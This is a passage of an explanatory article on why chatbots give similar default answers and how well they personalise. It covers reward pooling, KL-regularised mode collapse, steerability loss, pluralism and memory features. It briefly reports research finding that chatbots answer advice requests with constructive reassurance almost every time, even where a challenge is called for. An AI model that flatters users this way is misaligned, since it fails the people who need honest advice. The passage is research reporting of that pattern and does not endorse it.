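Researchers who tested only names would conclude that these models treat everyone nearly alike, while those who tested only explicit statements would find discrimination almost everywhere. Overall, results for the six cues were strongly correlated (0.91 to 0.96) because the question largely determines the answer, but the cues gave different results for the differences between groups, which such studies set out to measure. Real conversations produced differences in nine cases, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only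 two of them. On some tasks, the difference between Black and White users even reversed direction.

Weeber and colleagues consider real conversations the most realistic of the six cues, and conclude that studies using very explicit cues may overestimate personalisation. Most of their tasks required a yes, a no or a number, so the counts may not apply to questions about films or recipes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares a similar set of cues and adds dialect, by translating the questions into African American English. According to Weeber and colleagues' summary of that paper, dialect and explicit statements had the strongest effects.

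Still, Wang and colleagues recommend simulated users for routine testing because they improve on a bare API. Of their three simulations, the two that used other people's past chats gave less varied recommendations than real accounts did. The third, which used short profiles, tended to give more varied ones. Each profile combined a random character, such as a mayor working on public health in a village, with unrelated facts, such as having eight grandchildren. Few real accounts contain such vivid details about their owners. The researchers think such profiles are promising if they can be matched to real users, and they have published their field data partly for that purpose.

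### Since the field study

The field data are about a year and a half old, and both models have several successors. At the time of the study, ChatGPT personalised its answers mainly from a short list of saved memories. Wang and colleagues note that it can now draw on the user's full conversation history, but nobody seems to have repeated the study to find out whether the answers have become more personal.

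In early 2026, Rand Fishkin of the software company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe had 600 volunteers put 12 standard requests for brands or products to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, nearly 3,000 times in all. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that two answers contained the same list less than once in 100 times. Yet for some requests, certain names appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers. How similar the answers seem therefore depends on whether one compares whole lists or counts the leading brands. The published figures don't separate chance from the influence of the volunteers' accounts.

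Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, observed 20 people building personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory available. The participants wrote their own requests, so the differences between their websites can't be traced to their accounts alone. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 generate 800 websites from fixed requests that varied only in the user's name and age, with ten attempts for each invented user. The layout of the personal sites hardly changed, but older users' sites were more likely to include a photo gallery, and men's contained more blue. The models also built online shops with fewer files and less JavaScript for women than for men, from the same request.

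## Why training on pooled preferences produces one default answer

In the field study, nearly every ChatGPT user who asked what to cook got Italian and Mexican among the five suggestions. Most users' accounts contained little information that would lead the model away from its default answer, and that default was narrow. Much of the narrowness arises in post-training, because fitting one reward to many people's judgements can turn a slight majority preference into the answer almost everyone gets.

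### Many judgements, one reward

Suppose a developer asks 100 annotators (people who compare answers for the developer) to choose between two suggestions for dinner. Answer A, creamy pasta, wins 55 votes, and answer B, lentil curry, wins 45. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things by pairwise comparison that also underlies chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

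P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the rewards matters. Setting the probability to 0.55 and solving gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The reward model is a neural network that takes a question x and an answer y and returns a score, r(x, y). Training adjusts the network so that the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. The network has no input for the person who made each choice.

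A gap of 0.20 can therefore describe two very different groups. All 100 annotators may find the dishes about equally good and lean slightly towards pasta. Or 55 may love pasta and dislike curry, while the other 45 feel the reverse. Serving pasta to everyone would barely disappoint the first group, but it would give nearly half of the second group a dinner they dislike. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

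### From a small lead to near-certainty

The developer then trains the chatbot's model to earn high rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising the reward alone inevitably collapses the model's distribution of answers. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If P₀ is the starting distribution and P the trained one, the quantity to maximise is

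average reward − (1 ÷ β) × KL(P, P₀)

The KL divergence, KL(P, P₀) = Σ P(y | x) ln(P(y | x) ÷ P₀(y | x)), measures how far P has moved from P₀, and is zero if they are identical. The number β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. (Many papers use β for the inverse of this number.) The distribution that maximises the whole expression is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

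where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr). If pasta and curry start out equally likely, the gap of 0.20 has these effects:

| β | Odds of pasta against curry | Pasta | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 2% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the annotators' split. At β = 20, it almost never suggests curry, although 45% of the annotators wanted it. More comparisons would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the 0.20 gap more precise.

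Developers often use much larger values of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting equivalent to β = 1,000 here as common. At that value, a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by more than 10⁴³ at the optimum. Real training may stop long before the optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards.

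This result is reasonable for a model that knows nothing about the user. If each of the 100 people has a firm preference, always suggesting pasta satisfies 55% of them. Suggesting each dish in proportion to its popularity satisfies only 50.5% on average (0.55² + 0.45²), so varying the default answer would do little for someone who asks once and takes the first suggestion. A model that knew each person's preference could satisfy everyone.

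### Which answer wins

With three or more answers, the pooled reward can favour one that most people would not have chosen. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a score from voting theory, which they define as the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives:

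Borda(a) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over the n possible answers b

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the result with five people who rank three colours:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three people | Blue | Red | Green |

A colour earns a point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red scores 7, because all five people prefer it to green and two prefer it to blue. Blue scores 6 and green 2. Red wins, even though three of the five put blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, so red wins only because the options include a colour that nobody put first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the three people who like blue pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6 points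 to green's 5 and red's 4.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the prediction by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population with these preferences. After reward training, the model answered red almost every time. When they removed green from the comparisons and trained again, the model answered blue. They also tried a population whose preferences form a circle, so that no colour beats all the others. The model still settled on a single colour.

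They propose replacing the Borda rule with a maximal lottery, which chooses the option that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one, and otherwise draws at random among the contenders. A model trained to follow this rule answered blue in the five-person case and gave each colour about a third of the time in the circular one. But the two people who put blue last would still get blue. A different voting rule can change the default answer, but it still pools the votes. Giving the two groups different answers would require information about the user, or a reward fitted to each person.

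Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled reward makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone, however many there are.

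The grant example is hypothetical, but the same team also showed that pooling hides disagreement in real data. They used comparisons in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on these comparisons to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The annotators disagreed because they had been given different instructions, not because they had different tastes. A reward model that detects disagreement still does not identify which user wants which answer.

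### A liking for familiar text

Pooling may not be the only cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose one that would operate even if everyone agreed about quality. They argue that annotators favour conventional text, since psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. To model this typicality bias, they add a term to the reward that depends on how probable the answer was under the base model:

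r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln P₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (Their formula also has a noise term, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β r_true(x, y))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the only effect of training is to raise the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. A low temperature does the same thing. Suppose the base model suggests pasta, omelette and curry with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, as in the earlier temperature example. If αβ = 1, training changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%, exactly as a temperature of 0.5 would, but the change is now in the weights.

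To look for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that had been rated equally correct. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, an answer that was one standard deviation more probable under a base model had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, depending on the base model. The corresponding estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula because the researchers derived them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

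This evidence is correlational, and conventional answers may also be clearer or better organised, which a correctness rating would not capture. In a second test, five base models from Google, Alibaba and Meta gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, across four sets of preferences. But one of those sets recorded the preferences of GPT-4, so people's liking for the familiar can't be the whole explanation. How much variety typicality bias removes will remain a conjecture until someone tests it directly, by training one model on preferences with the bias and another on preferences without it.

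The researchers also recovered some of the variety by asking models for five answers with the probability of each. Creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for one answer at a time. So post-training had not erased the alternatives from the weights, but this does not show that typicality bias had suppressed them. In the same experiments, asking for a list without probabilities produced 59% to 89% of the gain from the basic version of the method, depending on the task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked no better than asking for all the answers at once.

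### Objectives with a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the training objective itself. They show that under common settings its optimal solution concentrates on one answer, so even perfect training with unlimited computing power would not fix the problem. One reason is that the exponential in exp(βr) turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability.

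The other reason applies when two answers get the same reward. They then get the same multiplier, so the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was in the base model. If the base model is six times as likely to suggest pasta as curry, the trained model will be too, whatever the value of β.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

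The runs that settled on 2 are harder to explain, because the optimum would have preserved the base model's preference for 1, so the course of training must matter too. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes the related argument that models collapse onto a few of many comparable outcomes because training maximises expected reward, and that weak penalties or too little exploration do not fully explain the collapse.

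GX-Chen and colleagues then changed the objective. For every answer above a quality threshold, they replaced the reward with

r′(y) = r(z) + (1 ÷ β) × (ln P₀(z) − ln P₀(y))

where z is a good answer that the base model finds likely. The rarer a good answer is in the base model, the larger its bonus, and the bonus exactly cancels the base model's preference. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. This is evidence from an intervention that the objective can cause collapse, although the task is extremely simple.

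Results on real chat requests were less clear. Two standard training methods slightly reduced the average number of distinct answers per request, from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88. Two versions of the adjusted reward increased it to 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. But an embedding-based measure of variety fell under all four methods, from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193.

Researchers also disagree about the penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual version, KL(P, P₀), is a reverse KL, which penalises a model only slightly for omitting some good answers. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and penalises omissions heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that changing the direction is not enough, because either version can have an optimum with one peak or several. In their analysis, the strength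 of the penalty and the size of the reward differences matter more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the qualitative prediction that if a model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, a weak penalty pushes it towards ever fewer valid answers.

### Which stage removes the variety

A model can lose variety before any reward is involved. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model in imitation training tends to spread its probability over everything in the examples. Its variety should therefore depend on how varied the examples are.

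Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this through Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes a copy of the weights after each stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through three stages: imitation training, preference training, and reward training. The preference stage used a method called direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reward training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between their embeddings. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety:

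| Version | Imitation | Preferences | Reward | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost most of its variety. Instruct started from the resulting weights and was then trained to imitate about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three of OpenAI's GPT models. This second round recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, but preference training then removed much of it again.

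The pattern suggests that variety falls more because the examples are narrow than because the model imitates them. But Think and Instruct also differed in their starting points and in whether they wrote out their reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the make-up of the training data determines when and how sharply variety falls, though not how much remains at the end. They call for direct tests of changes to the data.

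They did test one explanation directly, that written reasoning narrows the model to a single answer, by making the Think models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply on harder tasks, but the variety of the final answers hardly changed. They conclude that changes made at answer time can't solve the problem. This conclusion goes further than the test supports, because asking for several answers at once does produce more variety.

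Chat templates may also reduce variety. These are the fixed markers around each message that show the model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues' *The Price of Format* (2025) as evidence for this effect, but they do not separate it from the effect of the training stages in Olmo 3.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from the base model's additional wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Stories can't be divided into correct and incorrect, but their quality rose as their variety fell. The distance between Think's stories fell by 63%, yet a judging model preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. The stories became more similar in content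 even though their wording became more varied. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety.

The table doesn't measure the effect of pooling people's tastes, because some of Instruct's preference pairs recorded a GPT model's judgement and the reward stage used results that a program could check. RL-Zero shows that this kind of reward training can leave variety nearly intact, but its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

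### Collapse is not inevitable

If narrow examples reduce variety, examples from enough different people should restore it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with imitation training on survey answers. They measured variety by the chance C that two independent answers match, like the 66% in the dinner example, and compared the model with people:

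R = C(model) ÷ C(people)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's, while a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as they do.

The researchers used four small models from Google and Alibaba, along with three large surveys of public opinion and values. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before the extra training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth model's median was close to 1, but training on a small number of examples made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

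In a second experiment, on computer programs, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied. Training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people, model)

As the model's distribution approaches people's, the difference in variety has to shrink. Imitation training therefore has no built-in tendency towards collapse.

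This result does not extend to pooled rewards. If 55% of people choose pasta, successful imitation produces pasta 55% of the time, and reward training with a high β pushes the share up again. Skobelev and colleagues note that these effects of preference training persist however much preference data a developer collects. The median also does not show differences between questions and groups. Matching a group's spread of answers is different from predicting what one member would say, because a model that reproduces the 55–45 split perfectly still gives about half of the people a dish they would not have chosen.

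### Why different companies' models agree

None of this yet explains why models from different companies choose the same answer. One possible reason is that they start from similar text. Suppose two companies' base models suggest pasta, omelette and curry with slightly different probabilities, and that post-training at each company raises them to the fourth power. With invented figures:

| | Pasta | Omelette | Curry |
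|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Company 2, before | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Company 1, after | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Company 2, after | 80% | 19% | 0.6% |

Before post-training, the two models suggest the same dish 42% of the time. Afterwards they do so 76% of the time, although neither company copied the other. Both companies sharpened their model's distribution, which is enough to raise agreement because both base models already ranked pasta first. The effect is stronger if both companies' annotators also like pasta.

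Companies also train models on each other's output. One documented case is Olmo 3, whose training examples came from models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. A model trained to imitate another's answers will presumably pick up some of the ideas and phrases that appear most often in them. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o described iPhone cases in the same words, but so could advertising copy that both were trained on. Companies can also train on chatbot output unintentionally, as more of it appears on the web. Karouzos and colleagues cite research by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) in which repeated training on generated text gradually eliminated the rarer kinds of output.

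How much each of these contributes is still conjecture. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with other companies' output and one without it, and measure how closely each resembles those companies' models. The trend over time is inconclusive. The growing similarity that Patel and colleagues measured would be expected if models increasingly learned from one another, but the less conventional answers Parikh got from several newer Claude models show that newer training does not always increase conformity.

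## Whether the model can answer differently when told who is asking

A chatbot that gives nearly the same answer by default can still give different people different answers when it knows something about them. Suppose two chatbots both suggest creamy pasta 98% of the time when they know nothing about the user. When a user says she is vegan, the first suggests lentil curry 95% of the time, while the second still suggests creamy pasta 90% of the time. The second is nearly useless to her, but a researcher who tested only the default answers would find no difference between the two.

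Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use a similar example, a recipe that should change once the model learns that the user is vegan. They say a model shows default collapse when its answers concentrate on one perspective without any context, and steerability loss when instructions to take a different perspective become less effective. In the notation used earlier, default collapse is a property of P(y | x), and steerability loss is a property of P(y | x, c). A model can show default collapse without steerability loss. If a model were perfectly steerable, personalisation would only require finding out what the user prefers and putting it in the context.

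### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues examined whether training that narrows the default also damages steerability. They trained models towards one side of various disagreements and tested them during training. For this they used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question offers two possible actions, which express opposite ends of one of six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures.

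For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, making twelve copies. They used imitation training on Llama-3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. They also tried reward training on Llama-3.1 and direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini. They tested the models only on questions left out of training, which included every question about work or family.

The default test asked the question without naming a perspective. The steering test stated a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and ordered the model to follow it even against its own preference. The recognition test asked only which of the two actions fitted the principle. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model got it right for both ends of the dimension. The results for Llama-3.1 were:

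| | Before | After imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises which action fits either side | 76% | 11% |

The default starts at 50% because the copies were trained in opposite directions, so the original model's leanings cancel out. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 training steps. Steerability was also about 1% on the questions about work and family, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

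The training did less damage when the models answered in their own words. A judging model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant fully taking the requested side and 4 meant balanced. When the instruction opposed the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So on average the models still argued for the requested side, although they almost never picked it from a list of two. Most people ask chatbots for answers in prose, so the 0.9% figure is a poor guide to what they would see.

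### The strength of training and disagreement in the data

Raising β, which gives the reward more weight, shifted the default much as the exp(βr) formula predicts. With reward training, Llama-3.1 picked the trained side 52% of the time at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000.

Results from direct preference optimisation show most clearly that a model's default can collapse while the model remains steerable. Dierking and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every value of β they tried, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. A developer could therefore give a model a firm default and still leave it able to take another view.

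The results for the reward-trained models are harder to interpret. Their steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster at higher β, but in free text the models trained at low β were the least steerable. Some of these models had also become bad at answering at all. At β = 10, they assigned a combined probability of only 13% to the two permitted answer letters.

The researchers also added disagreement to the preference data by reversing the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. With a 75–25 split, the default at β = 1,000 was 93%, about the same as with unanimous data. The reward model had learned the majority's side as a general rule and scored it higher on nearly every question. With a 55–45 split, the default was 70%. The reward models scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of the held-out questions, and by tiny margins.

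### Recognising the requested view

When a model fails to follow an instruction, it may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify that answer but give the other one. In these experiments, recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

Dierking and colleagues then took the twelve Llama-3.1 copies that had lost their steerability and trained them on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, above where they had started. The default mostly stayed in place, at 90%, though it dropped to 35% in one copy. Steerability in free text also recovered, at least among the answers the judge accepted as valid, which averaged 87% of the total.

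This is encouraging because it suggests a developer can restore steerability without giving up the default. It is weaker evidence that the models had lost the ability to recognise the opposite view. A model that always picked its trained side, regardless of the question, would score zero on recognition, and one that guessed at random would score 25%. The trained models scored 11%, which looks more like a tendency to pick one side than an inability to recognise the other. They could also still argue for the opposite side in prose. The researchers acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other.

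A smaller experiment using Pew Research Center opinion surveys also complicates the link between recognition and steerability. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 towards the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability on political questions fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability to 66%.

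### Models that companies have released

Dierking and colleagues say that their experiments are not meant to describe deployed models, whose post-training usually combines many objectives and values. The experiments show what can happen when a model is trained only towards one preference, such as flexible travel plans. Finding out how much this has happened in real products requires testing them.

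In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared post-trained models released by Google, Alibaba and Meta with the base models they came from. Many of the tasks required the model to predict a person's next survey answer or rating from several others by the same person. The post-trained model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. Post-training had made the models worse at using examples to move away from their default answers, but not at using examples in general.

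The drop in accuracy was often small, between about half a point and two points on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Sorensen and colleagues also trained the base models on some of their more than 90 tasks and tested them on the rest. On those test tasks, the trained models were usually as steerable as the base models and sometimes more so.

For commercial chatbots, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used 101 questions from the same survey and 13 combinations of country and language. In one version of the prompt, the user said "I am from Egypt", or another country. A second version told the model to answer as if it were from there, and a third asked how someone from there would answer. The researchers measured how far each answer moved from the model's usual answer in English, and how much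 closer it came to the answers people in that country had given:

| Model | "I am from…": moved | Came closer by | "How would someone from… answer?": moved | Came closer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

All distances are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models' usual answers started 0.31 to 0.37 away from people's. When a user named a country, the answers changed noticeably but hardly became more typical of that country, and Qwen's became slightly less typical. Part of the change came from the language, since translating the question without naming a country moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137.

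Three of the four models did clearly better when asked for a forecast. This suggests that they had information about the country that they did not use when the user only mentioned living there. The gains were largest on religion, where differences between countries are well known, and smallest on subjects such as trust in institutions.

It isn't obvious that the models should have done more. Someone who says "I am from Egypt" and asks whether religion matters more than science may not want the most common Egyptian opinion repeated back. The scores also understate success, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with the spread of answers across a whole country, and no single answer can match a population that disagrees. The table does show that a change in the answer is not evidence of a good fit. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make this a general rule in *Pluralistic Alignment in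 Large Language Models*, where they say that tests of steerability should compare the new answer both with the old answer and with independent evidence of what the people in question think.

### Advice that should depend on the situation

Users often describe their circumstances without saying what kind of answer they want. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave 1,280 Reddit requests for advice to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model sorted the replies into five approaches: constructive reassurance, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, indulgent comfort, and harshness that offers no way forward.

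Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the chatbots' replies were constructive reassurance, compared with 46.2% of top-voted Reddit replies. The effective number of approaches was between 1.01 and 1.45 for the chatbots and 3.87 for people. The chatbots took the same approach nearly every time, even though they were given a description of the person's situation. The researchers stress that top-voted Reddit replies are not necessarily good advice, so the comparison shows how little the chatbots varied, not how often they were wrong.

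The same researchers looked for the cause by comparing Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. Constructive reassurance made up 26.9% of the base model's replies, 70.2% after imitation training and 74.0% in the final version. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to predict from the situation alone whether support, challenge or practical help was called for. The probe was right 65.4% of the time, averaged over the three, while the model's replies took the right approach 30.8% of the time. For situations that called for a challenge, the figures were 75% and 5%.

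A probe given only the words of the request, before the model had processed them, already reached 59.9%. Most of the information was therefore in the wording, and the probing results do not show that the model ever used it. So they do not establish that the model registers what is needed but fails to act on it, which would be the reverse of what Dierking and colleagues found.

Telling the model which approach to take helped only somewhat. Without guidance, at least one of six replies challenged the person constructively in 7.9% of the situations that called for it. Labels describing the right approach raised this to 21.7%.

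Training the model to imitate the Reddit replies made it as varied as people, but many of the more varied replies were bad. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, the model's was harsh and unhelpful 57% to 68% of the time. Kumar and colleagues got better results by having the model write its own replies, training it on those whose approach was closest to the human one, and then rewarding quality. In 56.3% of comparisons, people with experience of giving advice expected this model's advice to help more in the long run than the original model's. They also rated it as slightly more likely to do harm.

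### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want chatbots to reflect people's differences use the word "pluralism" for several aims. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term for the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Asked about dinner, the chatbot might suggest pasta, an omelette for someone with little in the fridge, and a curry for vegans.
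- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully taking a particular perspective when the context asks for it, as when the chatbot suggests a curry because the user is vegan.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 45% of people would choose curry, so does the chatbot.

Overton pluralism is useful when the chatbot knows nothing about the user, because users can choose among the views presented. But it requires longer answers and can give weak views more prominence than they deserve. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism in which the model is steered to a single user's perspective.

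Distributional pluralism is the easiest to mistake for personalisation. Suppose that 50 vegans and 50 lovers of creamy pasta ask what to cook:

| | Want | Get |
|---|---|---|
| 50 vegans | Curry | Pasta |
| 50 pasta lovers | Pasta | Curry |
| All 100 | 50% curry, 50% pasta | 50% curry, 50% pasta |

The chatbot's answers match the population's overall preferences perfectly, but every person gets the wrong dish. In a milder example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer an option, and the model reverses the two figures while still matching the overall preferences perfectly.

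This matters for the second remedy that Dierking and colleagues propose, which they call stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target q, the share of answers that should express each perspective, and training maximises

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × KL(P, P₀) − (1 ÷ η) × KL(p, q)

The first two terms are the usual objective. In the third, p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, and a smaller η holds p closer to the target. At the optimum,

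p(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α, with α = β ÷ (β + η)

where p_R(s) is the share that perspective s would have had without the third term. In the earlier vote between pasta and curry, ordinary reward training at β = 20 gave 98% pasta and 2% curry. With an even target and η = 1, the formula gives about 55% and 45%. Raising β further no longer drives curry out.

In two small trials, the researchers rewarded a Llama model for taking one side on one cultural dimension and set a target distribution for a second dimension. The rewarded side's share rose from 43% to 97% in one trial and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the second dimension, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one trial and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other.

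Stance-distribution matching is a method for distributional pluralism, so it changes the model's default mix of answers but does not determine who gets which answer. The version in the trials pools the answers to all the questions that bear on a dimension, to reduce the sampling needed. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, giving every user the same answer to each question. The method also does not guarantee steerability. Dierking and colleagues suggest combining it with recognition training but have not yet tested the combination.

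## What chatbots store about a user and how it reaches the answer

Even a perfectly steerable model can only adapt to facts in its context. Few people retype those facts with every question, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built software that records details from some conversations and adds them to others.

Suppose the person cooking for four mentions in March, while planning a camping trip with the chatbot, that their daughter has gone vegan. In November they open a new chat and ask, "What should I cook tonight?" For the remark to affect the recipe, the software must identify it as worth saving, save it, keep it when revising the saved notes, select it for the dinner question, and add it to the model's context. The model must then use it. The remark can get lost or distorted at any of these six steps.

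### From a remark to a recipe

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, could easily have missed the remark. It took notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip to Singapore, according to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*. Current products also save details without being asked. Claude stores individual topics as the chat goes on, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, so it might save that the daughter is vegan but not that she has a nut allergy.

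Some of what the software saves is false. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) recalls asking a chatbot to simulate stock-market investments for fun. Almost six months later, the chatbot reported how much one of the imaginary investments had gained. In the field study of real accounts, one ChatGPT user said that nothing in the saved memories was true, not even the name and age.

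A note can also lose an important detail. "The user's daughter is vegan" might become "the user is vegan", and the chatbot would then suggest vegan meals even when the daughter is out. In ChatGPT's older system, notes often went out of date because users had to manage the updates themselves. Notes could also contradict one another, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott. If the daughter started eating cheese again, the list might include both "the user's daughter is vegan" and "the user's daughter eats cheese".

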